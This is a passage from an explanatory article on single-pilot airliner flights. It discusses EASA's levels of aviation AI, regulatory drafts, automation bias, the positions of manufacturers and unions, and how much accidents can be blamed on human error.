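- Cross-checking: software could check some predictable tasks, but not every task and decision. A pilot who checks their own work is likely to repeat the mistake.
- Incapacitation: no available system detects it as reliably as a colleague does, especially when the pilot is confused or drowsy and not unconscious.
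- Sleep inertia: nobody knows how much a woken pilot can safely do, or how this varies between people.
- Physical needs: a pilot who is alone for over two hours can't leave the seat, even to use the toilet.

The conclusion means that safety is unproven, not that the researchers measured a higher accident rate. Manufacturers had said that their new aircraft would include systems for monitoring the pilot and supporting the handover, but gave no details, so the researchers couldn't assume that those systems would improve safety. The manufacturers may have had good commercial reasons for withholding the details, but a regulator can't approve a safety feature that it hasn't seen.

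AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA believes it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going further. The agency now plans to develop a "Smart Cockpit", with functions that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, and to prove it first in ordinary two-pilot flying. Starting there is sensible because a second pilot can catch the software's mistakes. However, experience with two pilots checking the software doesn't show what one pilot would miss.

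### Beyond an assistant

According to the companion report on full single-pilot flights, if the only pilot collapses, the aircraft has to choose an airport, fly there and land by itself. Rutten and colleagues point out that such an aircraft can already fly without a pilot, so the human's main value would be in deciding what to do when something unexpected happens. Until then, the pilot would be watching a machine, which is the position Bainbridge warned about.

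An AI copilot that only advises can't replace the second pilot, however good its advice is, because the replacement needs authority to act, as DARWIN's software had when it started an emergency landing. Some small aircraft already have an automatic landing system that a passenger can start with a button. Regulators also allow one pilot to fly several light jets, including the HondaJet and some Cessna Citations, but they accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

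An operator on the ground could take over part of the second pilot's role, and might supervise several flights and help one of them when needed. That would bring back a human check, but the operator would have to understand an unfamiliar emergency quickly, over a radio link that could fail or be attacked. Giving every flight its own full-time operator would avoid the first problem but save no staff.

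### EASA's levels of AI

EASA (2026) sorts aviation AI by how much it leaves to people. The cockpit examples are illustrations, not EASA's own.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting recorded flight data |
| 1: assistance | Supports a person's analysis or decisions | Ranking diversion airports |
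| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Taking over radio tasks when the pilot is busy |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention | Landing after the pilot collapses |

An AI copilot, as the term is used here, is a Level 1 system. An AI that shared the work as a colleague does would usually need to be Level 2, which EASA calls "human-AI teaming", and one that took over from an incapacitated pilot would probably need to be Level 3.

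In November 2025 EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI, its first regulatory proposal on the subject. The draft adapts the requirements of the EU's AI Act to aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as preparation for rules on assistance (Level 1) and teaming (Level 2). Halldale, an aviation training publisher, reports in *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* that the group that helped draft it included Boeing, Amazon and the FAA. The consultation was due to close in February 2026, and a second proposal applying the specifications to particular areas of aviation was due later that year.

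In September 2026, EASA still described the specifications as a proposal. Its Level 3 guidance is at an earlier stage, since EASA released a draft in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. No airline could use either document today to justify removing a pilot.

### What EASA expects on overreliance

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee those systems stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak protection, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about the bias only partly helped.

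EASA said in its September paper that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." It suggested that regulators ask developers whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. For an airliner with one pilot, that would mean asking whether someone who has been alone for two hours at night and has just heard a fire bell can assess a diversion plan.

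*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's slides on the agency's plans, shows overreliance moving from the ethics requirements to the human-factors requirements. This looks like an improvement, because human-factors specialists can test for overreliance by giving pilots wrong advice and counting how many follow it. A separate EASA objective requires Level 2 systems to carry no risk of manipulating the user's behaviour. That could be hard to judge when the influence is unintended, as with the red marks on Berlin's runway, which were not designed to steer pilots to Hanover.

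EASA also says that the more people rely on a system, the more evidence it should need. For AI tools used by aviation organisations, EASA would not always require formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the output. If regulators applied the same idea in the cockpit, a lone pilot who sees the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion shouldn't count as an independent check.

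### The US position

US rules require at least two pilots on scheduled airline flights, and the FAA doesn't appear to have proposed changing this. Some smaller charter aircraft can fly with one pilot and an approved autopilot. In 2018 Congress considered funding research on cargo aircraft with one pilot on board and help from the ground, but dropped the provision after pilots' unions objected.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with people. EASA's talk of human-AI teams fits poorly with that advice. Calling software a teammate might lead pilots to check it less, as people sometimes do in groups, but that is a guess.

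### Manufacturers, Merlin and the unions

Manufacturers argue that modern airliners are already so automated that one pilot can manage long stretches of cruise. In 2022, Airbus set out its aims for such flights, which included detecting drowsiness, simplifying the cockpit, reducing errors and keeping the pilot's responsibilities intact. Landing with two rested pilots might also be better than landing with two tired ones, but Rutten and colleagues couldn't tell whether pilots would end up better rested.

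Merlin, a Boston company whose software is meant to fly existing aircraft from take-off to landing, justifies its work by pointing to human error and pilot shortages. The strength of the shortage argument depends on the length of the flight. Letting one pilot sleep while the other flies doesn't reduce the number of pilots needed on a short trip, since both are still on board. On a long flight that now carries three or four pilots, it could reduce the crew by one or two. Rutten and colleagues found little economic benefit, but they assumed that the limits on pilots' working hours would stay as they are.

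The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, thinks the purpose is to stretch those limits. It objects to removing highly qualified safety professionals from the cockpit and says safety has to keep improving as traffic grows. If flights double and the accident rate stays the same, accidents will double too. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union in the United States and Canada, agrees and campaigns to keep two pilots in every airliner. After the study came out, FLYER reported that the European association considered the idea stalled for now.

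The unions have jobs to protect and the manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so their interests don't settle the matter either way.

Researchers also disagree. Don Harris, a British human-factors specialist who has long worked on single-pilot airliners, titled a 2023 article *Designing the Aircraft May Be the Easy Part*. Airlines would have other problems to solve, such as how future captains would learn the job without years beside an experienced one. At NASA, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues (2017) had airline pilots deal with mechanical failures in a simulator, both in crews of two and alone. Pilots flying alone reported a much higher workload and rated the flights as less safe, but all of them coped with the failure. Supporters of single-pilot flying can fairly cite that last result, and opponents can fairly reply that a few simulated flights would never reveal an increase in very rare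 accidents.

### Do most accidents come from human error?

Investigators find human error in most accidents, and supporters of automation often say it causes 70% to 80% of them. That figure is weak evidence of what would happen with fewer people.

Suppose that pilots make 100 dangerous slips over 100,000 flights, and that the second pilot catches 95 of them. The other five end in accidents. If software that catches only 90 replaced the second pilot, there would be ten accidents. Human error would still account for 100% of accidents, even though their number had doubled. The software would match the second pilot if it caught 95 slips, or if it still caught 90% but pilots flying with it made half as many.

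The 80% figure also counts only flights that went wrong. NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook et al., 2019) compares these with flights on which pilots handled a problem. There were 388 accidents among about 244 million airline flights in ten years, so an 80% share would make human error a factor in about 310. Pilots deal with an equipment malfunction on roughly 20% of normal flights, or about 49 million over the same period. That is nearly 160,000 such flights for every accident involving human error.

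This ratio exaggerates the pilots' contribution, because most of those malfunctions were too minor to cause a crash, and automation could have handled some of them. It also doesn't separate what the second pilot added from what one pilot could have done alone. But even if only one malfunction in 10,000 would have ended in an accident without the pilots, they would have prevented about 4,900 accidents, compared with the 310 in which human error played a part.

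Many accidents attributed to human error began with some other problem. At Kegworth, a fan blade broke before the crew shut down the wrong engine. With only one pilot, the blade would still have broken and the signs would still have been confusing, but there would have been one fewer person who might have noticed the mistake.
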